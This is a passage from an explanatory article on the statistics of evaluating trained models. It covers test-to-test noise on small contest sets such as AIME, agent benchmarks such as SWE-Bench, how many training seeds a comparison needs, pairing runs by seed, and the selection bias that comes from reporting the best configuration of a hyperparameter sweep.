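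The Open-RS models' published gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks almost disappeared, while DeepScaleR's gain persisted on both contests. But in the paper's opening figure, all the recent gains on AIME'24 lie within the spread of the starting model's scores. That spread describes single tests, and an average of ten is about three times as precise. The gains could therefore be real even though one test could not have detected them, and for DeepScaleR and FastCuRL the averages suggest that they are, at least for these trained models on these questions.

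The paper also concludes that reinforcement learning overfits, because gains on AIME'24 often failed to carry over to AIME'25. For FastCuRL this evidence is weak, since the two gains differ by 2.9 points with a standard error of about the same size. The pattern is much stronger in models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 and lost 0.9 on AIME'25, and Oat-Zero gained 7.3 and 0.1. These differences are too large to be explained by sampling noise, but they might arise because AIME'25 was harder for the starting model. It solved 20.7% of AIME'24 and only 8.7% of AIME'25, so AIME'25 may have had fewer questions that it was close to solving. On MATH500, which has many more questions, the same two models improved by 12 and 15 points.

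*A Sober Look* found larger and more consistent gains from supervised fine-tuning. OpenThinker, for instance, scored 30.5% on AIME'24, against 12.3% for a standard instruction-tuned model of the same size and family. This gap is too big to be noise, but it does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the fine-tuned models learned from solutions written by larger models.

### What changed by 2026

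Averaging scores over many answers per question is now common. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on training models for mathematics and code, found that the standard deviation of the AIME'24 score fell from 1.8 points with 16 answers per question to 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) used 32 answers per question on each AIME set and 4 on MATH500, explaining that scores vary more on small sets. It also fixed the evaluation seed at 42, which makes the score repeatable but doesn't make it depend less on chance.

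Newer papers often add contests held after the models' training data were collected, so that the models can't have seen the questions. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, tested six reinforcement learning methods on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 and three other sets, with 32 answers per question. Their main table has no error bars, but the *AceReason-Nemotron* figures suggest a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 points for each avg@32 score, which would give the gap between two scores a standard error of 1.7. Starting from an untuned 4-billion-parameter base model, their method led the runner-up on AIME 2024 by 20.2% to 15.3%, which is probably a real difference between those two trained models. Starting from a model that could already reason well, it led by 73.5% to 73.0%, a gap too small to show which is better.

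*TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 16 answers per question. Its 14-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% on AIME'24, and the best of five rival methods scored 61.2%. With a standard error of 1.8 points on each score, the 2.2-point gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, needs more caution on a small set because, when researchers sample exactly k answers, each question contributes only a yes or a no, however large k is. In the second comparison by Yeo and colleagues, the starting model and all six trained ones had pass@32 scores of either 83.3% or 86.7% on AIME'24, so they differed by at most one question. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, tested one set of weights with two system prompts, one of which asks the model to criticise its own steps. Average accuracy on AIME'24 was 27.9% with both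 prompts, but pass@8 was 63.3% with one and 56.7% with the other, a difference of two questions.

Another response to small sets is to generate several versions of each question, as *VAR-MATH* (2025) does by replacing the numbers in contest problems with symbols. It obtained 126 versions from the 24 of 30 AIME'24 problems that could be converted, and reports that scores varied less. Versions of one problem tend to be easy or hard together, which is why Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. If every version were exactly as hard as its original, the 126 questions would provide no more information about general ability than 24 do, and the question error in the worked example would rise from 7.3 to 8.2 points.

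Some papers now report results more carefully. *Residual Advantage* (2026) gives scores for each of three seeds and their standard deviation, and warns that the standard deviation is neither a standard error nor a confidence interval. *Projected Distillation* advises readers to ignore differences below about 6 points on AMC'23, which has 40 questions.

Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) measured both errors from the worked example in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*. In their method, a model samples 32 solutions to each problem, finds the most common answer, and learns to imitate a frozen copy of itself that can see one of the solutions reaching that answer. When they re-tested fixed models with three evaluation seeds, avg@32 on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points. Training on the AIME'24 questions, without their answers, raised the score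 by 12.1 points. Evaluation noise alone would put an interval of about ±3 points around that gain, while a bootstrap over the 30 questions gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 19.8 points.

Their results on contests that the model had not trained on show why a general claim needs the wider interval. One model, trained on AMC questions, gained 7.0 points on AIME'24, 2.5 on AIME'25 and 1.0 on 29 questions from AIME 2026. A paper that tested only on AIME'24 would have reported a gain seven times as large as one that tested only on the AIME 2026 questions.

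### Agents on longer tasks

An agent that edits software may take dozens of steps on one task, and each attempt is expensive, so researchers often test it only once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how far off the result of a single test can be. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which automated tests check the agent's fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and pass on the results) and two temperatures. Testing each of the 12 combinations ten times took 60,000 attempts.

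Depending on the combination, the best and worst of ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. One agent averaged 31.4%, with scores from 28.8% to 32.4%. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median noise level, detecting a true 2-point difference between two agents takes about 9 tests of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Their calculation assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It applies to two finished agents on these 500 tasks.

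Setting the temperature to zero did not make the results repeatable. It did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and in one it cut average accuracy from 31.4% to 20.4%. Rounding differences can still change a word, and the next step builds on the changed text. In one example, two attempts at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The attempt that searched a single file put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

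With 500 tasks, the error from the choice of questions is much smaller than in a mathematics contest. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between tests. The combined error of a single test is √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. Subtracting the variance between tests leaves an error of about 1.5 points from the choice of tasks. Averaging ten tests would reduce the error from variation between tests to 0.5 points but would not change the error from the choice of tasks.

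Some agent benchmarks are as small as a mathematics contest. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tested one agent five times on 32 items. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. The overall quality score, which combines several measures, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale because the differences between runs on individual items mostly cancelled out.

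A handful of repeated tests can also agree by luck. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six tests on 300 software tasks scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points, and the paper called the variation relatively low. Its own results suggest that the true standard deviation is higher. The chance of solving a task at least once in two attempts was 23.89%, compared with 17.94% in one. If a task's success rate is p, that difference is the average across tasks of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt. The expected standard deviation of the overall score is therefore √(0.0595/300), or 1.4 points, nearly three times the reported figure. With that much variation, six tests would agree this closely only about one time in fifty. Researchers who test an agent at least twice can make the same calculation from the results for individual tasks, which reveal more about the noise than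 a few overall scores do.

### Why testing again cannot replace training again

These repeated tests all use the same trained model, so their scores all reflect the same chance effects from training and don't show how a second training run would have turned out.

*Projected Distillation* describes a method that corrects a model's failed solutions with as few edits as possible, then trains the model to prefer the corrected versions. Starting from a model that scored 70.9% on MATH500, three training runs scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8%. Their average is 58.3%, well below the score before any training. The first run's score had a standard error of 0.3 points across three evaluation seeds, so that run alone would have suggested a reliable gain of 4 points.

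The second model's low score on MATH500 is hard to interpret. On a separate set of held-out mathematics problems, the three training runs averaged 76.0% with a standard error of only 0.6, so their scores cannot have differed there as much as they did on MATH500. The second model may have lost an ability that the held-out problems did not test, or something may have gone wrong with its answers on MATH500. In either case, further tests of the first model would not have revealed the problem.

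Repeated training runs don't always differ much, but finding that out requires training the extra models. When Gkountouras and colleagues repeated their AIME'24 training three times, the new models scored 46.0%, 46.2% and 42.6%, compared with 44.6% for the original. The standard deviation of the four scores is 1.7 points. Evaluation noise was 1.2 points for the original model, so training contributed roughly 1.2 as well. On the larger AMC set, three training runs differed by less than a point.

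## How many seeds does a comparison need?

The simplest comparison is between two training methods, each with one configuration fixed in advance, each trained with n seeds and tested on the same questions. The required n depends mostly on the ratio of the difference worth finding to the between-run standard deviation.

### Welch's t-test

A t-test divides the difference between two averages by the standard error of that difference. The result, t, is large when the gap is big compared with the noise. Welch's version estimates the spread of each method separately, so it still works when one method is more erratic than the other. With n runs of each method,

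$$t=\frac{\bar{y}_1-\bar{y}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n+s_2^2/n}}$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the measured standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this far from zero if the two methods had the same true average. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two variants of DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions such as joint movements. Each was trained with five seeds on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot. One variant explores by adding random noise to the robot's actions, the other by adding it to the network's parameters. Their average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference of 1,382 has a standard error of √(1,341²/5 + 990²/5), or 745, so t is 1.85. With this few runs, t would have to exceed about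 2.3 to be significant at the 5% level, and the p-value was 0.1.

### From a standard deviation to a number of runs

If two methods have the same between-run standard deviation σ and each is run with n seeds, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is σ√(2/n). When n is large, the difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

If Δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the measured difference below the line half the time. The *power* of a comparison is its chance of detecting a real difference of a stated size, and here it would be only 50%. For 90% power, Δ has to sit another 1.28 standard errors above the line, because a normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean only 10% of the time. So Δ must equal (1.96 + 1.28) × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

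$$n=2\left(\frac{(z_{\text{significance}}+z_{\text{power}})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applies this formula to the 4.4-point standard deviation of its three Greek runs. To detect a 6.3-point gain, 2 × (3.24 × 4.4/6.3)² gives 10.2, or 11 seeds per method. Detecting a 3.2-point gain takes 40, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. The team lacked the resources for either. Accepting 80% power replaces 1.28 with 0.84 and lowers the requirements to 8 and 30 seeds per method.

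A set-up whose scores vary less between seeds needs far fewer of them. With the 0.8-point standard deviation that Ma and colleagues measured for search agents, this formula implies that 4 seeds per method would be enough to detect a 2-point gain, and 14 would be enough for a 1-point gain.

The number of seeds needed can differ widely between two measures of the same models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model with six seeds and divided the word error rate of the worst-served group of speakers by that of the best-served group. Detecting a change of 0.5 in this ratio with 80% power takes 5 seeds when the groups are ethnic groups and 94 when they are accents. They describe these numbers as accurate only to an order of magnitude, and take 94 to mean more seeds than anyone will train. With six runs, the standard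 deviation is so uncertain that the 95% range for the estimate of 94 is about 40 to 560.

Ginjala and colleagues use a related rule for comparing two single runs. If the between-run standard deviation is known from elsewhere, the runs must differ by more than 2.77 standard deviations (1.96 × √2). That would be 2.2 points for the search agents and 12.2 for the Greek models.

### Why the formula is too hopeful for small n

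The cut-off of 1.96 is correct only when the spread is known. In practice, researchers estimate the spread from the same few runs, whose results can be close together by chance, making t too large. The t-test corrects for this by using a higher cut-off when there are fewer *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. With n runs per method and equal measured spreads, there are 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom, so the cut-off is 2.78 for three runs per method and 2.31 for five.

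The smallest difference that can be significant is the cut-off times the standard error. With three runs per method, this is 2.78 × √(2/3), or about 2.3 measured standard deviations. With five, it is about 1.5. The table also gives the power for three true differences, assuming that scores are normally distributed and that both methods have the same true standard deviation.

| Runs per method | Smallest significant difference, in SDs | Power if the true difference is 1 SD | 2 SDs | 3 SDs | Average overstatement of a 1-SD difference when significant |
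|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 16% | 46% | 78% | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 1.5 | 29% | 79% | 98% | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 0.9 | 56% | 99% | Over 99% | 1.3 times |
| 20 | 0.6 | 87% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 1.1 times |

According to the formula, three runs per method should detect a difference of 3 standard deviations with more than 90% power, but the actual power is 78%. The correction adds about one run per method, which matters much more when the formula gives 3 runs than when it gives 40.

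Unequal spreads raise the cut-off further. If a new Greek recipe scored 80 on all three of its runs, it would lead the average of the three existing runs by 6.2 points, and t would be about 2.5. But only the old recipe's runs would show any spread, which leaves two degrees of freedom and a cut-off of 4.30. The lead would therefore not be significant, even though every new run beat every old one.

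A larger problem is estimating the σ in the formula, which researchers usually do from a small pilot study. Colas and colleagues calculate that with five pilot runs, the measured standard deviation is 6% too low on average. An underestimate of 40% is well within the normal range of error. If the true difference is 0.9 standard deviations, a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, needs 17 seeds per method to reach 80% power. A researcher who had underestimated the standard deviation by 40% would choose 7 and have slightly less than an even chance of detecting the difference.

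They advise running a pilot with at least 20 seeds and then using more runs than the formula gives. Few teams that train language models could do this, since the pilot alone would cost more than most published comparisons. The Greek study had only three runs from which to estimate σ, and across the 95% range for σ, the estimate of 11 seeds could be anywhere from 3 to about 400.

### False positives with few seeds

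Henderson and colleagues showed that two groups of five runs from one configuration could look like different algorithms. Colas and colleagues got the same kind of result with DDPG. They compared two sets of five runs of identical code and found a significant difference (p = 0.031).

A 5% test should occasionally produce such a result, so they also measured how often it happens. They took 42 runs of one DDPG configuration, repeatedly drew two groups at random, and tested them against each other. Because both groups came from the same configuration, every significant result was a false positive. With five runs per group, Welch's test had a false-positive rate somewhat above the intended 5%. They also tested a bootstrap interval, which is computed by resampling the runs and indicates an effect if it excludes zero. Its false-positive rate was about 10%.

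The bootstrap does badly with few runs because they rarely include the extremes that more runs would reveal. If each method has three runs and all three of one method's runs beat all three of the other's, every resampled difference has the same sign, so the interval excludes zero. This happens 2 times in 20 when the two methods are identical, so the false-positive rate is at least 10% whatever the distribution of scores.

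Colas and colleagues therefore recommend Welch's test, advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, and suggest a significance level stricter than 0.05. The measured rates come from one algorithm on one task, where the scores seemed to form two clusters. The case against the bootstrap is more general, because the calculation for three runs doesn't depend on the task.

### When a small study finds an effect, and when it doesn't

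Suppose a new method is better by 1 point and the between-run standard deviation is also 1 point. With three runs per method, the comparison will be significant about 16% of the time. A gain of 1 point is well short of the significance cut-off, so when the result is significant, chance has usually added to the real gain. The average gain among the significant results is about 2 points, twice the true gain. With five runs per method, the average is still 1.7 times the true gain.

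So a small study that finds a significant effect gives a poor estimate of its size, even if it was run properly. A team that then plans a replication around the published 2 points will plan only a quarter of the runs it needs, will probably find nothing significant, and may conclude that the method doesn't work.

That conclusion would also be a mistake, because a result that isn't significant shows only that the data are compatible with no difference. They may be equally compatible with a large one. In the comparison of exploration noise above, the 95% interval for the gain ran from about −360 to 3,130, so the second variant could have been slightly worse or almost twice as good. When Colas and colleagues ran ten seeds of each variant, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant.

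Claims that two settings perform equally well often rest on this error. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of training runs, describes an early finding that storing a model's weights in 4-bit rather than 16-bit format did not reduce quality. The finding came from one seed, and Verma retracted it after checking old claims against the measured variation between seeds.

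To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers have to choose a margin in advance, say 1 point, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within it. If the methods are equal, this takes about as many runs as detecting a 1-point difference would. Even so, papers often treat equality as the default when a comparison finds no difference.

### Pairing runs by seed

Some comparisons can get by with fewer runs by giving both methods the same seeds and analysing the difference within each pair. If ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds, the variance of the average difference over n pairs is

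$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{d})=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n}$$

If both methods' scores vary equally across seeds, pairing runs by seed multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the paired scores. At a correlation of 0.9, a tenth as many runs give the same standard error. At zero, pairing doesn't change the variance, and a negative correlation increases it.

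Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this in a simulated economy where 100 households and a government all learn by reinforcement. One version let the government pay a universal basic income, the other did not, and both used the same 22 seeds. The correlations between paired runs for national output and wealth inequality ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's goal. When the goal combined output with equality, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The paired interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Matching the paired precision with independent seeds would have taken roughly 20 times as many runs.

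Sharma suggests that the seed determines which of a few tax regimes the learning settles into, and that adding basic income only adjusts the outcome within that regime. The results for national output fit this explanation, since they differed much less between the versions with and without basic income under one seed than they did between seeds.

Other settings may not show a similar correlation. The two grid-world networks that Reveron-Fonseca trained on shared seeds varied as if the seeds were unrelated. In language-model training, a shared seed can fix the order of the prompts and the initial adapter weights, but the two methods soon generate different answers and learn from those. Pairing seems more promising when two methods differ only slightly or when the environment supplies most of the randomness, but Sharma's evidence comes from one simulator.

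Pairing also raises the test's cut-off, which the variance formula leaves out. A paired test has n − 1 degrees of freedom, whereas an unpaired test has up to 2(n − 1). With three pairs the cut-off is 4.30, against 2.78 for an unpaired test, so pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.6. The correlation must exceed about 0.3 with five pairs and 0.14 with ten.

Pairing didn't help in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compared its method with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the average of 14 visual benchmarks. DAPO scored 84.64, 84.18 and 84.79 with three seeds, and the new method scored 87.88, 87.88 and 87.29 with the same seeds. The paper's paired test gave t = 9.0 and a 95% interval of 1.64 to 4.65 points for the gain. The gain is clear with either a paired or an unpaired test, but the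 correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.7, so the unpaired test gives a higher t, 11.7, and a narrower interval, 2.4 to 3.9 points.

The negative correlation is probably due to chance. Two unrelated sets of three numbers have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about half the time. Since three pairs can't show whether pairing is worthwhile, researchers need to choose the test before they see the scores. Picking the test with the smaller p-value afterwards would raise the false-positive rate.

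Three seed pairs are also too few to check the t-test's assumption that the differences follow a bell curve. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, compared GRPO with a version that encourages varied correct answers. Over three seed pairs, average accuracy rose by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 for a 7-billion-parameter one. A paired t-test on either set gives p of 0.005 or less, but Fu and colleagues claim only that the gain is repeatable, not that it is strongly significant. Their caution is reasonable, because a sign-flip test, which assumes only that each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign, cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs and needs at least six to get below 0.05.

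### One method, two measures, three seeds

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) gives enough detail to show what three seed pairs can and can't settle. GRPO gives every correct answer in a group the same credit, so a common type of solution receives more total credit than a rare one. The paper's method, Cue-GRPO, sorts correct answers by the kinds of mathematical step they contain and shifts credit towards the rarer kinds. It should help most when a model gets many attempts at each problem.

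They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both methods and sampled 256 answers to each of 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. The main experiment used seed 42, and they added two more seeds to check stability. All scores are percentages.

| Seed | GRPO pass@1 | Cue-GRPO pass@1 | Difference | GRPO pass@256 | Cue-GRPO pass@256 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (main) | 7.6 | 8.6 | +1.0 | 47.8 | 52.2 | +4.4 |
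| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | −0.1 | 43.3 | 46.7 | +3.4 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | −0.5 | 44.4 | 46.7 | +2.3 |
| Average | 8.2 | 8.4 | +0.1 | 45.2 | 48.5 | +3.4 |

For pass@1, the average difference is 0.13 points with a standard error of 0.45 (t = 0.3). This is evidence of neither a gain nor equality, since the 95% interval runs from −1.8 to 2.1 points, which is wide relative to the baseline of about 8%.

The average difference in pass@256 is 3.4 points, with a standard error of 0.6. With two degrees of freedom, t is about 5.6, p = 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.8 to 6.0 points.

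The main experiment used the seed that most favoured the new method on both measures. A reader who saw only that seed would put the gains at 1.0 and 4.4 points instead of 0.1 and 3.4. The seed may not have been picked for its result, since 42 is a common default and one of any three seeds has to come out best. Cao and colleagues report results for all three seeds and give average gains for their summary scores.

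The significance test for the main result compares the two seed-42 models problem by problem. Cue-GRPO produced more correct answers on 29 problems and fewer on 15 (p = 0.049). The average difference was 2.52 correct answers out of 256, which is the same 1.0-point pass@1 gain. The test is some evidence that these two models differ, but it can't show that the methods differ. The pass@1 gain disappeared with the other two seeds.

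The evidence for pass@256 is also weaker than a t of 5.6 suggests. The three differences are 4, 3 and 2 problems out of 90, and a model solved many of the deciding problems only once or twice in 256 attempts. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 would go unsolved in more than a third of repeat tests.

The calculation used earlier for SWE-agent gives a rough estimate of this noise when a batch of 128 attempts replaces the single attempt. The rise from pass@128 to pass@256 estimates the variance of a yes-or-no result after 128 attempts. Across the three seeds, that rise averaged 6.5 percentage points for Cue-GRPO and 5.1 for GRPO. If the variance is similar after 256 attempts, testing noise alone gives each difference a standard deviation of √((0.065 + 0.051)/90), or 3.6 points.

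The three observed differences have a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. If the true standard deviation were 3.6, three differences would be this close together about one time in twelve, so luck has probably made the paired test look stronger than it should. Using 3.6 instead of 1.1 lowers t to about 1.6, and Welch's test, which ignores the pairing, gives 1.5. All three differences favour Cue-GRPO, as did a single comparison on a Llama model, by 3.4 points. The gain at pass@256 may well be real, but the results from three seeds do not establish it.

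### Would intervals or effect sizes need fewer runs?

Some researchers would object that significance tests are the wrong tool. Two different training methods almost never have exactly equal averages, so a test with enough runs will almost always reject the hypothesis that they do. The 5% threshold is a convention, and p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 provide nearly the same evidence. Readers want to know how large the gain is, so papers should report an interval for it or an effect size, which is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation.

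This is sound advice on reporting, because an interval of −1.8 to 2.1 points is much more informative than "not significant". But it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, because an interval uses the same standard error and cut-off as a test. A 95% interval for the difference excludes zero exactly when the matching t-test gives p < 0.05. With three runs per method and equal measured spreads, the interval extends 2.3 standard deviations either side of the measured difference. Reducing that distance to 1 standard deviation takes 9 runs per method, and reducing it to 0.5 takes 32. For the Greek models, an interval of ±3.2 points would take about 16 runs per recipe. That is fewer than the 40 in the power calculation only because it is a weaker requirement. If the true gain were 3.2 points, an interval that wide would include zero about half the time.

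Effect sizes are harder to estimate than plain differences because the standard deviation in the denominator is uncertain too. With three runs per method, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

Fewer runs are enough when the goal is only to choose between two methods. Sharma points out that the chance of getting the direction right depends on the same ratio as power, the true difference divided by its standard error, but starts from 50% instead of 5%. If the true difference is 1 standard deviation, the better method will have the higher average 76% of the time with one run each, 89% with three and 94% with five. A team picking a recipe for its next model can reasonably choose the one with the higher average over three runs, although a test on three runs each would detect a difference of this size only 16% of the time.

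## What happens when only the best of many settings is reported?

The tests described so far assume that researchers fix one configuration per method before they see any scores, but most teams run a sweep first and report the configuration that scored highest. That configuration usually came first partly because it is good and partly because its run was lucky. *Selection bias* is the amount by which the best of several noisy results overstates its true value.

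### The expected maximum

Suppose a team trains each of the 27 configurations in a grid once. All are equally good, with a true average score of 50%, and the between-run standard deviation s is 2 points. Most of the scores fall between 48% and 52%, but the team reports only the highest, which will be around 54%. This overstates the method's performance by about 4 points, even though nothing went wrong in any run.

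If scores follow a bell curve, one score lies less than x standard deviations above the mean with probability Φ(x), and all K scores do so with probability Φ(x)ᴷ. Averaging the highest score over this distribution gives

$$\text{selection bias}=\kappa_K\,s,\qquad \kappa_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the density of the bell curve. The multiplier κ depends only on the number of configurations. If the team averages n runs per configuration, s/√n takes the place of s.

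| Configurations | Multiplier κ | Bias with s = 2 and one run each, in points | Bias with three runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

A common shortcut for the multiplier, √(2 ln K), is much too high for small sweeps. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, while the true multiplier is 1.03.

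The multiplier keeps growing, though slowly. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that researchers can keep raising the reported score of an unchanged algorithm just by trying more configurations. Doing this with their own algorithm misleads readers, and doing it with the baseline makes the baseline look too strong, so they may discard a good idea.

When scores don't follow a bell curve, the bias can be much larger or smaller. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained DQN, an older algorithm that learns the value of each action, 250 times with default settings on a pole-balancing task. About 70% of runs scored around 20 and the rest around 250, for an average near 90. If nine configurations all behaved like this, at least one would score around 250 in 96% of sweeps, and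 the team would report a success even though the algorithm usually fails. The Greek fine-tuning runs showed the opposite pattern, with two good scores and one failure. If one run in three fails like this, the best of nine overstates the average by about 2.5 points, half of what the formula gives.

### Equal grids can still favour one method

Even when both methods use the same grid, reporting the best score can favor one of them, because the bias is proportional to the between-run standard deviation s, which can differ between methods. Suppose two methods are equally good, but s is 4 points for one and 1 point for the other. With 27 configurations and one run each, the best score overstates the first method by 8 points and the second by 2. The noisier method therefore appears 6 points better, and it would score higher in more than 99% of such comparisons. With three runs per configuration,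 the spurious gap is still 3.5 points.

In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in choosing among trained models. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained model play its game 100 times. Scores often varied widely between plays. PPO's scores on Breakout covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level, and another algorithm's scores on Q*bert formed two clusters, so the models rarely scored near the average. In some cases all ten models had similar score distributions, so a researcher who sampled only a few plays from each could have mistaken luck in those plays for a difference between seeds.

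With this much variation, choosing a model by its highest score favors erratic play. Suppose model A averages 200 with a standard deviation of 20 between games, and model B averages 180 with a standard deviation of 60. Over 100 games, A's best game will be about 250 and B's about 330, so B is chosen even though it is worse on average. Choosing by the mean is much safer but can still pick the worse model. With five games per model, B has the higher mean about 24% of the time, compared with 6% if its games varied as little as A's. Clary and colleagues call this a second-order effect. Their evidence is the shape of the distributions. They did not select models and retest them to measure how much performance each rule loses.

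### When the configurations really differ

Real sweeps contain good and bad configurations, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang give a formula for this case. They study systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best, but the statistics are the same. If the true averages of the configurations have a standard deviation of τ, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²), and

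$$\text{selection bias}=\kappa_K\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

The table applies this to 27 configurations with one run each and s = 2. All figures are in points, and the middle columns show differences from the average configuration.

| True spread τ | Winner's measured lead | Winner's real lead | Real lead of the best configuration | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
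| 1 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 |

Tuning helps in every row but the first, and the reported score is too high in every row. The configuration with the highest score is often not the best one in the grid. When τ is 2, it falls short of the best by 1.2 points on average.

Configurations that fail outright reduce the bias less than one might expect. If 18 of the 27 collapse and the other nine are equally good, the best score is selected from those nine, and the bias is still 3 points.

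On public leaderboards, real differences between entries can reduce the bias that comes from reporting the best score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the choice of tasks biases the top score on SWE-Bench Verified. The leaderboard had 173 entries on the same 500 tasks, with two tied for first at 79.2%. If all the entries were equally good and their errors independent, the bias would be nearly 5 points. The estimate was only 0.9 points, because many entries are not close to the top and the same tasks tend to be hard for all the leaders. Even so, seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated bias for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

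### Winners that did not carry over

The direct way to measure selection bias is to train the winning configuration again with new seeds. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) did this for three automatic tuning programs in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*. Random search draws configurations at random, DEHB screens many of them with short runs, and PB2 adjusts the settings of several agents during training. Each program had a budget of ten full training runs. The table shows the results when the programs tuned on a single seed, and lower scores are better.

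| Task | Tuning program | Score on the tuning seed | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | DEHB | 71 | 341 |
| Acrobot | Random search | 78 | 137 |
| Acrobot | PB2 | 305 | 354 |
| Pendulum | PB2 | 78 | 841 |
| Pendulum | Random search | 89 | 168 |
| Pendulum | DEHB | 112 | 151 |

On Acrobot, DEHB looked best on the tuning seed but was far behind random search on new ones. On Pendulum, the order of all three programs reversed. When Eimer and colleagues repeated the tuning, the scores on new seeds varied a lot (a standard deviation of 183 for DEHB on Acrobot and 580 for PB2 on Pendulum), so the new order is uncertain too. The table does show that scores on tuning seeds are a poor guide to the order on new seeds. In a harder test on the video game Bigfish, with five tuning seeds, one PB2 result was still about five times worse on new seeds.

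Picking the best of many noisy scores probably doesn't explain the whole gap between scores on the tuning seeds and scores on new seeds. If it did, averaging over more tuning seeds would shrink the gap. For random search on Acrobot, the gap shrank from 59 with one seed to 11 with three, but for DEHB it grew from 271 with one seed to 386 with five. Reporting only the tuning scores would have hidden the gap.

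Patterson and colleagues measured how often tuning with few runs leads to a false ranking. They trained every configuration of four algorithms (48 or 72 per algorithm) 250 times on each of six small tasks, which gave them a reliable ranking, and then drew smaller samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers. With three runs per configuration, 47% of the simulated papers ranked the four algorithms incorrectly on Acrobot and 54% did so on a task called CliffWorld. With 30 runs, these figures fell to 22% and 14%. On the pole-balancing task, 7% of the rankings were wrong with three runs and none were wrong with ten. Some of these errors would have occurred without any tuning, because noise alone can swap two algorithms that perform similarly.

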